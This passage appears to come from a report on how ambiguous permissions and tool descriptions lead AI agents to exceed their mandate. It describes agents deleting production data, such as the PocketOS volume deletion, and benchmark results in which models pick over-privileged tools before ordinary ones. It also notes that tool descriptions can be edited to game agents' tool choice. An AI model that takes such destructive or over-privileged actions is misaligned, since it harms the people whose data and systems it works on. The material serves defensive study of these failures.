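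It is also unclear who judges whether a backup is "needed". Many style guides for requirements recommend the active voice because the passive hides who does what, as in the manager's sentence. "Backups that the database team no longer needs" would at least identify whose needs count. Without this, an agent might go by when someone last opened each file. That is reasonable evidence for a test file but very poor evidence for a backup, which nobody opens until something has gone wrong.

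### What a permission leaves open

The twelve readings all concern what the manager allowed, but the status of everything else is unclear too. The manager's sentence doesn't mention the 50 new test files. An agent told to free up space could conclude that these are off limits because the manager allowed only old ones, or that it may delete them because nobody has forbidden it.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to allow it.

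This distinction matters for an agent because the absence of a rule about new test files is not evidence that the manager approves of deleting them, since the manager may never have thought about them. Von Wright did not regard weak permissions as norms at all, because a lawgiver leaves many acts unregulated. The distinction can seem unnecessary because, as Ryding (1982) observes about criminal law, an act either falls under a penalty clause or does not, so it seems it must be either forbidden or permitted.

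Software needs a rule for cases nobody thought of. Under default-deny, it blocks every action that no rule allows, while under default-allow, it permits every action that no rule forbids. The shop's access token uses default-deny.

Plain language has no such setting, and permission for one thing may or may not exclude others. "You may take an apple" suggests that you may not take a pear, because people seldom need permission for something they could do anyway. But "you may use the lift" does not suggest that you may not use the stairs.

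A list of prohibitions tends to make readers assume default-allow, where anything not prohibited is allowed. Under PocketOS's ban on destructive git commands, for example, deleting a storage volume was at most weakly permitted. But applying default-deny literally to prose instructions would be unworkable. The manager, for instance, never gave permission to list the contents of the buckets, and the agent can't clean up without doing so.

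A careful assistant would choose between the two defaults case by case. They would list the buckets, because doing so is incidental to the task. They would leave the new test files alone, because the manager would have had no reason to write "old" if the permission also covered new files.

Some gaps are deliberate. Massey and colleagues note that lawyers may require "reasonable" encryption instead of naming a method that could be outdated in a few years. The health records rule lets users authorised for emergencies see records during an emergency, but doesn't define "emergency". Of the 17 people who reviewed the text for the study, 13 marked the omission as intentional. A shop could likewise allow its agent to restart the payment server "in an emergency". This can be sensible if the author realises that the agent will have to judge what counts as an emergency.

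### Ambiguities that readers resolve differently

Many ambiguous sentences do no harm. "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze" has two readings, but few readers would think "they" means the trucks. Chantree and colleagues call an ambiguity innocuous if only one interpretation would be reasonable and nocuous if several would be. Massey and colleagues describe this distinction but left it out of their own study, because applying it to a law takes legal knowledge that their participants might not have had. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, apply the idea to words such as pronouns that refer back to something else, and call an ambiguity nocuous when readers interpret the text differently.

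By this definition, whether an ambiguity is nocuous depends on who reads the text. If everyone at the web shop knows that production backups must not be touched, the staff will all read the manager's sentence the same way, and its ambiguity is innocuous for them. The agent has only the text in its context, so it may read the sentence differently. Colleagues who share the manager's background could therefore easily miss the problem when reviewing the sentence.

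Berry and colleagues describe an ambiguity that even specialists missed. One requirement was that some pumps shut off whenever the water level in a tank stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level could mean the average or the lowest level during that time, among other possibilities. The software engineers assumed the lowest without noticing that they had made a choice. But the tank had large, rapid waves, so the water could become dangerously high and the pumps would keep running because the troughs kept dipping below the limit. Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because the text had not mentioned waves.

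They call it unconscious disambiguation when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. An agent can appear to do the same, since its tool call reflects one reading and gives no sign of others.

Davis proposed a simple test for ambiguity, which is to ask ten people what a sentence means. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Someone else might still read it differently even if all ten agree.

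People also disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. Massey and colleagues gave students on a graduate privacy course 50 minutes to examine 104 lines of the health records rule. The 17 students whose answers they used marked an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, most often vagueness. The six types covered 97.5% of the ambiguities the students found. The students also noticed several subtle ambiguities that the researchers had missed despite reading the text many times.

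However, the students' agreement on whether a paragraph was ambiguous was barely better than chance, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their interests seem to have influenced what they noticed. Those who leaned towards business or law found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as the business and law group. A permission for an AI agent therefore needs at least two reviewers, preferably from different professions.

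Contract law interprets ambiguous text against the party that wrote it. Applied to a permission written by a manager, this rule would favour the agent's wide reading over the manager's narrow one. The rule might divide losses fairly afterwards, but an agent should not use it to decide whether to delete a backup.

### Automatic detectors

A program can check a permission every time someone edits it. Many such programs look for smells. A smell is a surface sign in a text that suggests a defect without proving one. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, built a checker for eight smells based on ISO 29148, an international standard for requirements:

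- subjective language, such as "user friendly"
- ambiguous adverbs and adjectives, such as "significant"
- loopholes, such as "as far as possible"
- open-ended terms, such as "sufficient"
- comparatives
- superlatives
- negative statements
- vague pronouns

The checker looks up some of these in a dictionary of suspect words and finds others by analysing the grammar.

Femmer and colleagues ran the checker on about 250,000 words of requirements from the carmaker Daimler, the chemical company Wacker, the software firm TechDivision and student projects. It produced about 44 flags per thousand words. They checked 616 flags by hand and searched four documents for faults the checker had missed. On average, 59% of the flags were correct (precision), and the checker flagged 82% of the real faults (recall).

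Precision ranged from 96% for subjective language to about 25% for vague pronouns. The documents were in German, whose grammar often makes clear what a pronoun refers to, so results for English could differ. Staff at TechDivision reviewed 20 of the flags, considered 65% relevant, and would have acted on half.

The checker has two weaknesses when applied to permission text. None of the eight smells concerns how words group, so it would miss the three possible groupings in the manager's sentence. It also treats negative statements as possible defects, because a requirement that only rules something out may not specify what the system should do instead. It would therefore probably flag "Never delete production backups", which could be the most useful sentence in the permission.

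Chantree and colleagues' detector for coordination ambiguity uses statistics on how often words occur together. Femmer and colleagues list its recall as between 2% and 58%, so even at its best it missed about four in ten cases.

Researchers disagree about how much recall an ambiguity checker needs. Some, including Berry, argue that it should be close to 100%, since otherwise a person has to read the whole document anyway. The program SREE aims for this by using large word lists, and about a third of its flags are false alarms. Femmer and colleagues reply that people use spell-checkers every day even though these miss many errors.

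Their reply is convincing for long specifications, but a permission may be only a few sentences long, so a person can and should read all of it. A checker is then mainly useful for pointing out words that the reviewer has stopped noticing. According to *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements*, a tool can at best show potential ambiguities, and its user has to determine which are real.

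Word lists are also little help with a sentence that means different things to readers with different knowledge. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language*, try to detect such sentences by simulating readers with different levels of expertise. Their program works in several steps:

1. A language model picks out terms that readers could reasonably interpret in more than one way and writes a question about each, such as how often "regular" reports should appear.
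2. The program searches the rest of the specification for answers. If it finds an answer to every question, it treats the requirement as clear.
3. Otherwise, it searches three collections of Wikipedia articles. The smallest represents a novice's knowledge, a larger one an intermediate reader's and the largest an expert's.
4. It takes the three most relevant passages from each collection and looks for a set of three, one from each, that are all very similar. If there is no such set, it flags the requirement as ambiguous.

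Nair and Anish tested the program on two US transport specifications with 288 requirements, 76 of which domain experts had labelled as ambiguous. They used 60% of the requirements to decide how similar the passages had to be, which left about 115 for the test. GPT-4o-mini, the best overall of four language models, had a recall of 0.75 on one specification and 0.76 on the other, with a precision of 0.73 and 0.76. These scores are averages over the ambiguous and the clear requirements, so the program didn't necessarily catch three quarters of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model might well do better at identifying ambiguous terms.

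A better model would still not prevent every miss. The program missed the ambiguity of "data submission errors" because the three collections returned passages that were similar but equally vague. It also wrongly flagged text as ambiguous when the missing detail was in an outside document. No Wikipedia article would include how long the web shop's manager wants to keep a backup, so the shop would have to add its own retention policy, if it has one, to the search.

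The program also suggests rewritten requirements, which can be worse than the originals. In one case, it changed a road traffic system's "measures of effectiveness" to measurements of daylight. Nair and Anish therefore require an analyst to approve each rewrite.

Both evaluations used requirements documents, so the scores may not apply to tool descriptions and permissions. Berry and colleagues consider two manual methods perhaps the most effective. One is to compare how different people interpret the text, and the other is to tell the author what one has understood so that the author can correct it. They warn that these methods take more resources than others, but applying them to a permission of two or three sentences takes little effort.

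### A checklist for reviewers

Von Wright's chapter *The Analysis of Norms* divides commands, permissions and prohibitions into six parts, which are useful for finding what a permission leaves out. They are the character (whether someone must, may or must not do something), the content, the condition under which the norm applies, the authority that issues it, the subject it addresses, and the occasion. The manager's sentence has a clear character, "may", and a clear subject, "you". Its content can be read in twelve ways, its condition depends on an unnamed judge, and it does not identify the authority. It gives no occasion, so the agent can't tell whether the permission covers one clean-up or every future one.

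Reviewers can put these questions to any permission, and the first five to a tool description as well:

1. Could a verb such as "remove", "archive" or "manage" cover a more destructive action than the author meant?
2. Where "and" or "or" joins several words, which of them do the surrounding adjectives and clauses describe?
3. Do "all", "any", "not" and "only" each have a single possible meaning in the sentence?
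4. What will "it", "current", "latest" or "today" refer to at the moment the agent acts?
5. Which words have borderline cases, and has the author set a limit or deliberately left the judgement to someone?
6. Who gives the permission, to which agent, on what condition, and for how long?
7. May the agent do things that the text does not mention, and if so, which?
8. If two people who don't know the author's intentions each list the objects the agent may delete, do their lists match?

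## Deciding which ambiguities are worth fixing

Asking those eight questions about a few permissions and tool descriptions soon produces a long list of words that may be ambiguous. Fixing all of them takes time, and some fixes make the text longer or rule out choices the author wanted to leave open. Knowing how much harm ambiguous text does would help in deciding which to fix, but the studies disagree. Most of the evidence comes from software projects, where people build a system from written requirements.

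Fewer studies measure the harm that ambiguities cause than the number of style guides suggests. Zhao, Alhoshan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Processing (NLP) for Requirements Engineering*, reviewed 404 studies and found that most proposed a solution and tested it only in a laboratory or on an example. Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024), in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements*, cite a survey of 57 publications that proposed signs of a badly written requirement. Only 40 discussed the harm these faults cause, and only 11 had data on it.

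### Surveys and experiments

Companies often mention unclear requirements when researchers ask them what goes wrong. Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started the NaPiRE survey series in 2012, according to *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016). *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs* (2017) reports that 228 companies in 10 countries answered the 2014/15 round.

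*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports on a survey of 74 Brazilian organisations, each of which could name up to five critical problems. Incomplete or hidden requirements were named by 31 organisations (42%), and 12 ranked them first. "Underspecified" requirements, defined in the survey as too abstract, were also named by 31, but only three ranked them first.

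These are opinions about causes, and a team whose project went badly may prefer to blame the document. Both complaints are also mainly about missing information, not sentences with two readings.

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording. In 2014, Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò gave 15 university students seven one-sentence requirements and asked them to draw a domain model of each (a diagram of the people and things in the sentence and the links between them). Seven students received active sentences and eight received passive versions. For example, "The system shall be capable of returning the search results" became "The search results shall be returned", which omits the system that returns them.

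Students given the active versions of the seven sentences missed 4.14 links on average, compared with 7.88 for students given the passive versions. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would be unlikely (p = 0.02). The groups did not differ significantly in how many people or objects they missed, although the usual reason for avoiding the passive is that it hides who acts.

Frattini and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for two problems they saw. Each student had seen only one version, so differences in skill between the groups could look like an effect of the wording. A student who leaves out an object must also leave out its links, so some links were missing because their objects were. After the reanalysis accounted for both problems, passive sentences still led to slightly more missing links, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In an earlier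 study by Krisch and Houdek, experts in the car industry judged real requirements and considered most passive sentences unproblematic, since the surrounding text often supplied what was missing.

The same group then ran its own experiment, described in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five participants from industry and universities each modelled four requirements: one without a seeded fault, one with a passive verb, one with an ambiguous pronoun and one with both. Because everyone worked under all four conditions, differences in skill could not distort the comparison as easily. One requirement was for the system to store a research object in a database "if it contains a CC license", where "it" could grammatically refer to the object, its file format or the database.

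The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to predict 6,000 outcomes for each condition. The table shows how often a fault led to more or fewer errors than the clean requirement did. The remaining cases showed no difference.

| Fault | More wrong links | Fewer wrong links | More missing links | Fewer missing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive verb | 11.5% | 10.5% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
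| Ambiguous pronoun | 44.6% | 5.2% | 51.2% | 20.2% |
| Both | 31.5% | 6.9% | 49.4% | 22.2% |

Ambiguous pronouns clearly led people to connect the wrong things, while passive verbs hardly did. Frattini and colleagues therefore advise companies to look for ambiguous pronouns and not to spend dedicated effort on the passive. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) combines three studies of the passive and likewise finds a slight negative effect on how complete the models are.

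For permissions, a wrong link is the more worrying error. Someone who connects "it" to the wrong database has a definite but mistaken idea of what to empty, which can lead to a wrong-target action. But a mistake in a diagram may not cause a failure, because a colleague may correct it before anyone writes code.

### Defects traced back to the text

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, started instead from the failures of a data processing system in the Netherlands. The system had taken more than 40,000 hours of work, against an estimate of 10,000. The project was abandoned in May 2009 after independent testers found over 100 blocking issues, and the contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

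Three experienced professionals who did not know the project each wrote down how they understood 102 of its 279 requirements. Between them, they had two interpretations of 41 requirements and three of another 25, so about two thirds of the sample was ambiguous in practice.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then examined 40 of the 109 most serious issues. They blamed ambiguity only if four conditions held:

- The software satisfied the requirement on a valid reading.
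- The testers rejected it because of a different valid reading.
- The testers were not just asking for another design where the contractor was free to choose.
- Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

Only one issue met all four criteria, even though the sample deliberately included five that had looked like ambiguity. It came from a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". Making them faster took about 550 hours, or 2% of the 30,000-hour overrun.

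*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study, of 40 projects at a Dutch financial institution. The researchers ran an ambiguity checker on each project's requirements and compared the flags in projects that stayed within budget with those in projects that went over. In one of their nine samples, projects within budget had 0.021 flags per character and projects over budget had 0.018. That difference was not significant (p = 0.331), but projects within budget had more flags per character in all nine samples, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

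They also applied the same four conditions to 100 of the 389 defects from a document management project. Ambiguity had caused three of them. In one, the system had to create a PDF version "of a native format", and the developers had covered Word files but the tester expected other formats too. All three defects appeared easy to fix.

The first study covers only one project, and the second covers only one institution, which the study describes as good at dealing with ambiguity. Budget overrun is a crude measure of harm because many things besides ambiguity affect it. The checker misses some ambiguities that depend on context.

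The four conditions also miss some ambiguities, because they detect one only when the testers and the developers read the text differently. If both groups misread it in the same way, the testers accept the software and nobody logs a defect. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, and that the result can be disastrous.

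### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. Counting ambiguous sentences shows how many chances there are to misunderstand, while tracing defects shows how many misunderstandings survived until testing. The two counts can therefore differ widely without contradiction. In de Bruijn and Dekkers's project, 66 of 102 requirements had several readings, but only one of 40 issues came from them.

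Philippo and colleagues conclude that teams resolve most ambiguities while they design and build the software. The participants in Frattini and colleagues' experiment worked alone, and the supervisor prevented them from talking to each other. The contractor in the Dutch project, however, knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held 180 hours of workshops with the customer. Part of the harm from ambiguity is therefore hidden in the time people spend talking to resolve it.

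The result also depends on how ambiguity is defined. De Bruijn and Dekkers attributed 27 of the 40 issues to incorrect implementation, but when they re-examined 13 of these, they found no requirement at all for nine. They had already attributed five other issues to missing requirements, so at least 14 of the 40 concerned something the document never mentioned. If incompleteness counted as a type of ambiguity, the text would look much more harmful, and the result would be closer to what companies told NaPiRE.

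The evidence does not support fixing every flagged word. Krisch and Houdek showed practitioners the output of a detector for "weak words", and its precision averaged only 12%, according to Femmer and colleagues. *On the role of ambiguity in RE* (2010) argues that treating ambiguity as a defect to avoid at all costs is too simple.

### From software teams to agents

If people make ambiguity harmless by talking to each other and knowing the business, the sceptical results apply to agents only as far as agents can do the same. Philippo and colleagues interviewed four experts, who said that skilled teams, frequent feedback and knowledge of the business reduce the risk from ambiguity. They said that time pressure, politics, large teams, cultural differences, formal processes and multiple locations increase it. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they are a useful basis for comparison.

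Agents differ most from human developers in the feedback they get. Philippo and colleagues describe developers who can ask a question without going far from their desks. An agent can ask too, but only if it notices an ambiguity, and its user may be asleep. It can also finish before anyone sees what it is doing, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

A language model may know more about databases in general than most of the web shop's staff, but it doesn't know that the shop once had to restore a six-month-old backup unless somebody puts this in its context. In Frattini and colleagues' experiment, ambiguous pronouns seemed to do less damage when participants knew the subject matter, although the data were too uncertain to confirm this. Formal processes increase the risk because people then rely on documents instead of talking, and an agent that works from a system prompt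 and a tool description is an extreme case of this.

Agents also lack a safeguard present in both Dutch studies, where testers found the defects before the software went into use. An agent with access to live storage acts on its interpretation immediately.

Repetition makes this worse because an agent interprets a standing permission again on every run, whereas a development team settles the meaning of a requirement once and the finished program follows it. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of misreading the permission on each run, and the shop uses the agent for 50 clean-ups a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

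On the other hand, an agent can inspect its environment quickly and easily. If someone tells it to delete "the old customer database", it can list the databases, and if only one fits the description, the ambiguity disappears. It can also look up when each backup was made, or check a folder for links before deleting it. These checks resolve ambiguity much as the surrounding text did for requirements written in the passive voice in the car industry.

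But the shop's agent can find out the age and size of every production backup by inspection and still not know whether the manager meant the permission to cover them. Inspection is therefore more useful for working out which object a phrase refers to than for working out what the principal wants.

The low defect rates from human projects are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will go wrong. The experiments with isolated readers seem closer to an agent's situation, though an agent usually has more context than a single sentence. Frattini and colleagues suggest running similar experiments on AI models, with model version and context window size among the factors.

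### A rule for ranking defects

Reviewers can still use these studies to decide what to fix first. The following rule is a proposal drawn from the evidence; none of the studies states or tests it:

*priority = chance of divergence × damage × share of the damage that nobody can undo*

The chance of divergence is the proportion of readers whose interpretation differs from the author's. The rule includes it because many ambiguous phrases never mislead anyone. Reviewers can estimate it as de Bruijn and Dekkers did, by having people write down their interpretations separately before comparing them. The readers should be outsiders who have only the text the agent will have. Comparing their answers with the author's, and not just with each other's, catches mistakes that all the readers share.

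Damage is a score from 0 to 10 for how much harm the worst plausible reading would cause. The worst reading matters more than the most likely one because an agent gives no warning of which one it has adopted.

The last factor ranges from 0, if the shop could restore everything, to 1, if it could restore nothing. It substitutes for the testing phase that agents lack, because reversing a mistaken action is like catching the mistake in testing.

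The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to three defects at the web shop, two in the manager's permission and one in the colleague's request, "Free up some space before Monday". It assumes that ten people have read the texts, that the manager meant only test backups, and that the storage service keeps no copies of deleted objects.

| Defect | Chance of divergence | Worst plausible reading | Damage | Share nobody can undo | Priority |
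|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "old test" describes "backups" | 0.4 | The agent deletes all 35 production backups | 10 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Who decides what is "no longer needed" | 0.3 | The agent judges by when someone last opened a backup, and deletes the same 35 | 10 | 1 | 3.0 |
| How much space is "some" | 1.0 | The agent frees too little, and the colleague has to ask again | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The word "some" ranks last among the ambiguities to fix, even though a word-counting checker could easily flag it and all ten readers disagree with the colleague about the amount. An agent that freed as much space as possible would still delete only what the permission covers, so any serious damage would come from the permission rather than from this word.

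The phrase "no longer needed" leaves out who decides what is needed. The experiments on the passive found this kind of omission fairly harmless, but it ranks high here because of what the agent might delete. An average effect across many requirements is weak evidence of how much harm one sentence that controls access to backups could do.

The first two defects depend on each other. If the manager changes the permission to "old test files and old test backups that are no longer needed", the second defect can no longer expose production backups, and the worst outcome is the loss of 40 old test backups. If the shop rates that damage at 2, the priority of the second defect falls from 3.0 to 0.6. Reviewers should therefore fix the defect at the top of the list and then score the others again.

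An action counts as reversible only if somebody is likely to notice it in time to undo it. Railway's 48-hour window for reversing deletions would help a shop that lost its live database, because customers would complain within minutes, but it might not help a shop that lost its backups, since months may pass before anyone looks for them.

A small group of readers can also miss an ambiguity. If none of ten readers interprets a phrase differently from its author, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Finding no disagreement is therefore not a good reason to leave a phrase alone when acting on its worst reading would destroy something irreplaceable.

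Whether an ambiguity is worth fixing depends on how much work the repair takes. The manager needs only two more words to repeat "old test" before "backups". Other repairs take longer. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in about half a day, not counting the time to check the new text with the customer. The average requirement grew from 25 words to 46, and the review panel then found four of the five unambiguous. Removing the vagueness from the fifth would have meant prescribing a particular solution, which the customer had not wanted. A vague word can stay if the author left the choice open on purpose and a wrong choice would do little damage.

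## Checking and repairing tool descriptions

The web shop's manager can repair the permission by adding just two words. The storage tool's description, "Manages storage buckets and their contents", is harder to fix because its developer wrote it for every customer and knows nothing about this shop. An agent that understands its permission perfectly can still exceed it if it can't tell from the description what a call will do.

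### What a description should contain

A model has to predict the effects of a call before making it. The table shows what information this requires and what the shop's agent can't infer from those six words.

| What the model needs to know | What the shop's agent can't tell |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether "manages" includes deleting |
| Effects on stored data | Whether anyone can restore a deleted object |
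| Objects reached | Whether the tool works on production buckets as well as test buckets |
| Limits | Whether one call can empty a whole bucket |
| Parameter meanings | Whether a path that ends in a slash selects everything in the folder |
| When not to use the tool | Whether it is safe on objects that other software is still reading |
| Difference from similar tools | Whether another tool moves objects to cheaper storage instead |

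An agent can learn some facts about a tool by trial and error. If it gets the format of a date wrong, the server returns an error and the agent tries again. But it can't safely test whether a deletion is permanent. The most important facts for preventing overreach are therefore how a call affects stored data and which objects it can reach. The name `--shadow-database-url` conveyed neither in the case where Prisma reset a live database.

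An unclear description of a tool's parameters can lead a model to fetch or change more data than it needs to. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two descriptions of a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance. The original requires either a period or a start and end, but it doesn't name the start and end parameters or give a date format. In the paper's illustration, a model with this description uses the period and fetches several years of prices to answer a question about one month. The revised description names `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format, so the model requests only the dates it needs. Fetching too many share prices does little harm, but the same fault in a deletion tool's description could lead a model to delete several years of files.

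Advice on writing tool descriptions rarely covers the tools' limitations. Hasan and colleagues gathered 15 sources of such advice, in addition to Anthropic's documentation. Nine of them cover the tool's purpose and eight cover parameters, but only two cover limitations.

### Defects in published descriptions

Hasan and colleagues used this advice to derive six components of a good description: purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, parameter explanations, examples and sufficient length. Three small language models then scored each component from 1 to 5 in the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. An average below 3 counted as a smell.

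Limitations were missing or inadequate in 89.8% of the descriptions, guidelines in 89.3% and parameter explanations in 84.3%. The purpose was unclear in 56%. Only 25 tools, or 2.9%, had no smell, and dropping the requirement for examples would have added only one more. Servers maintained by companies such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft did not score significantly better than those maintained by the open-source community. PayPal's description of `create_invoice`, for example, is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link", which leaves it unclear whether PayPal also sends the invoice to the customer.

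Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied far more servers (10,831). They also paired each tool's description with its code and had GPT-4o-mini list the problems. This produced 18 types of smell, which they sorted into four dimensions of quality.

They then tested how much each dimension affects a model's choice of tool. For ten types of server, they generated descriptions that were good or poor in one dimension and kept the code the same. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that the model had to rely on the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini received 100 requests for each type of server, ranging from "Read file" to requests that gave the full path and the reason.

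| Dimension | Common smells, with the number of cases | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Repeated tool names (7,894); confusing account of what the tool does (3,572) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | No description of what the tool returns (3,093); missing side effects (773) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
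| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Functionality mattered most for the shortest requests, which gave the model little else to go on. Completeness mattered more as requests became more detailed.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had chosen evenly.

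These results show that descriptions influence agents, but not that better descriptions keep agents within their permission. All five servers in a group could do the job, so choosing one over another was neither right nor wrong. A tool can also become more popular without its description becoming more informative. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increase how often models use it. Such edits could make a destructive tool do more harm. If the storage tool's developer added "Use this tool to free up space", the shop's agent would probably choose it more often, but the description would still omit that deletions are permanent.

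### What fuller descriptions gain and cost

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether fuller descriptions help agents complete tasks. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the descriptions of 202 tools, with the examples and some of the limitations drawn from logs of real calls. Agents based on four models then attempted 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, navigation and web search.

The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points. Of 24 combinations of model and area, 13 improved and four got worse. In finance, one model's success rate rose from 40% to 72.5%, while in web search another's fell from 27.3% to 18.2%.

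The median number of steps per task rose by 67%. This matters for safety as well as cost, since each extra call is another chance to change something. But the increase may not be due to the descriptions, because Hasan and colleagues tested only the new descriptions on three of the four models and took the "before" figures from an earlier study. They ran both versions on the fourth model, Qwen3-Next. With the new descriptions, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2% and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0.

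Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time with only the purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5% with the full description. Hasan and colleagues suggest that some of the extra text is more likely to confuse a model than help it. For example, the rewritten limitations of one finance tool included the warning "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". Leaving out the examples made no significant difference in any of the five combinations they tested, and no single set of components worked best in every case.

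Developers who want to save space can therefore drop the examples first, but dropping limitations requires more care. Hasan and colleagues ranked the components by how many tasks the agents completed, and a sentence such as "Deletions are permanent" may not help an agent complete a task. It is useful because it keeps the agent from making some calls, and this benchmark did not count avoided calls.

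### Descriptions that do not match the code

A clear and complete tool description can still be wrong about what the tool does. The scoring models in Hasan and colleagues' study received the description and parameters but not the code, so they would have scored such a description highly.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of descriptions with code is better suited to finding such errors. Besides the 3,449 cases of wrong parameter meanings, it found 931 cases in which the code did something the description didn't mention and 773 in which the description left out side effects. In another 572, the description included something the code didn't do. These counts are rough because GPT-4o-mini made the judgements and the paper gives no error rate for them.

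Undeclared behaviour and missing side effects are the most dangerous of these faults, because an agent can follow its permission exactly and still destroy data through a tool that seems harmless. Describing behaviour that the tool doesn't have usually just makes a task fail, but it is dangerous when the missing behaviour is a safeguard. If the storage tool's description mentioned a recycle bin that the developer never built, the agent might delete objects freely, expecting to be able to restore them.

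Bug reports may not reveal these mismatches. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) presents a classification of faults built from 407 closed GitHub issues related to MCP. It defines a fault as a discrepancy between what the software should do and what it does, which covers a false description if the description counts as the requirement. But people report only the problems they notice. If a tool deletes more than its description mentions, its users may not notice for months, and may then blame the model.

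The surest way to check a description is to run the tool. Hasan and colleagues gave each tool at least one task that should succeed and one that should fail or return nothing. Through these tests, they found that the Yahoo Finance tool returns no prices when the start and end dates are the same. A developer can test a destructive tool similarly in a scratch account. For the storage tool, that would mean deleting an object and trying to restore it, uploading a file to a path already in use, and deleting a path that ends in a slash. The developer should repeat these tests whenever the code changes, since an update can make an accurate description false.

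Attackers sometimes write false tool descriptions to manipulate an agent. Clearer writing does not protect against this separate threat.

### Tools with more power than the task needs

Even an accurate description may not stop an agent from using a tool that is too powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three that have more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete it. For example, an agent that has to change one employee's manager can use the normal staff system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

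Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made agents more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

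These actions are over-scope even though the user got the right result. Yang and colleagues had removed tasks whose wording made the ordinary tools look weak or the powerful ones look preferable, so the agents made these choices with fairly neutral descriptions. The actions are therefore not evidence that poor descriptions cause over-scope behavior.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]", to the end of each tool description. In some runs they also told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, and to retry or try similar tools after an error before moving to a more powerful one.

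The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of runs in which each used a powerful tool. "Too early" means the model used one before trying every ordinary tool.

| Model | Too early, no label | Too early, label | At all, no label | At all, label | At all, label and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
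| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The labels marking which tools were powerful clearly reduced early use of those tools, but often only delayed it. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one. Retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. When the model also had the instruction on how to act on the labels, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

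Parkinson and colleagues also tested labels that gave each tool's typical response time. The labels did not reduce early use of powerful tools. On DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it by 12.1 points, so irrelevant text in a description can do harm.

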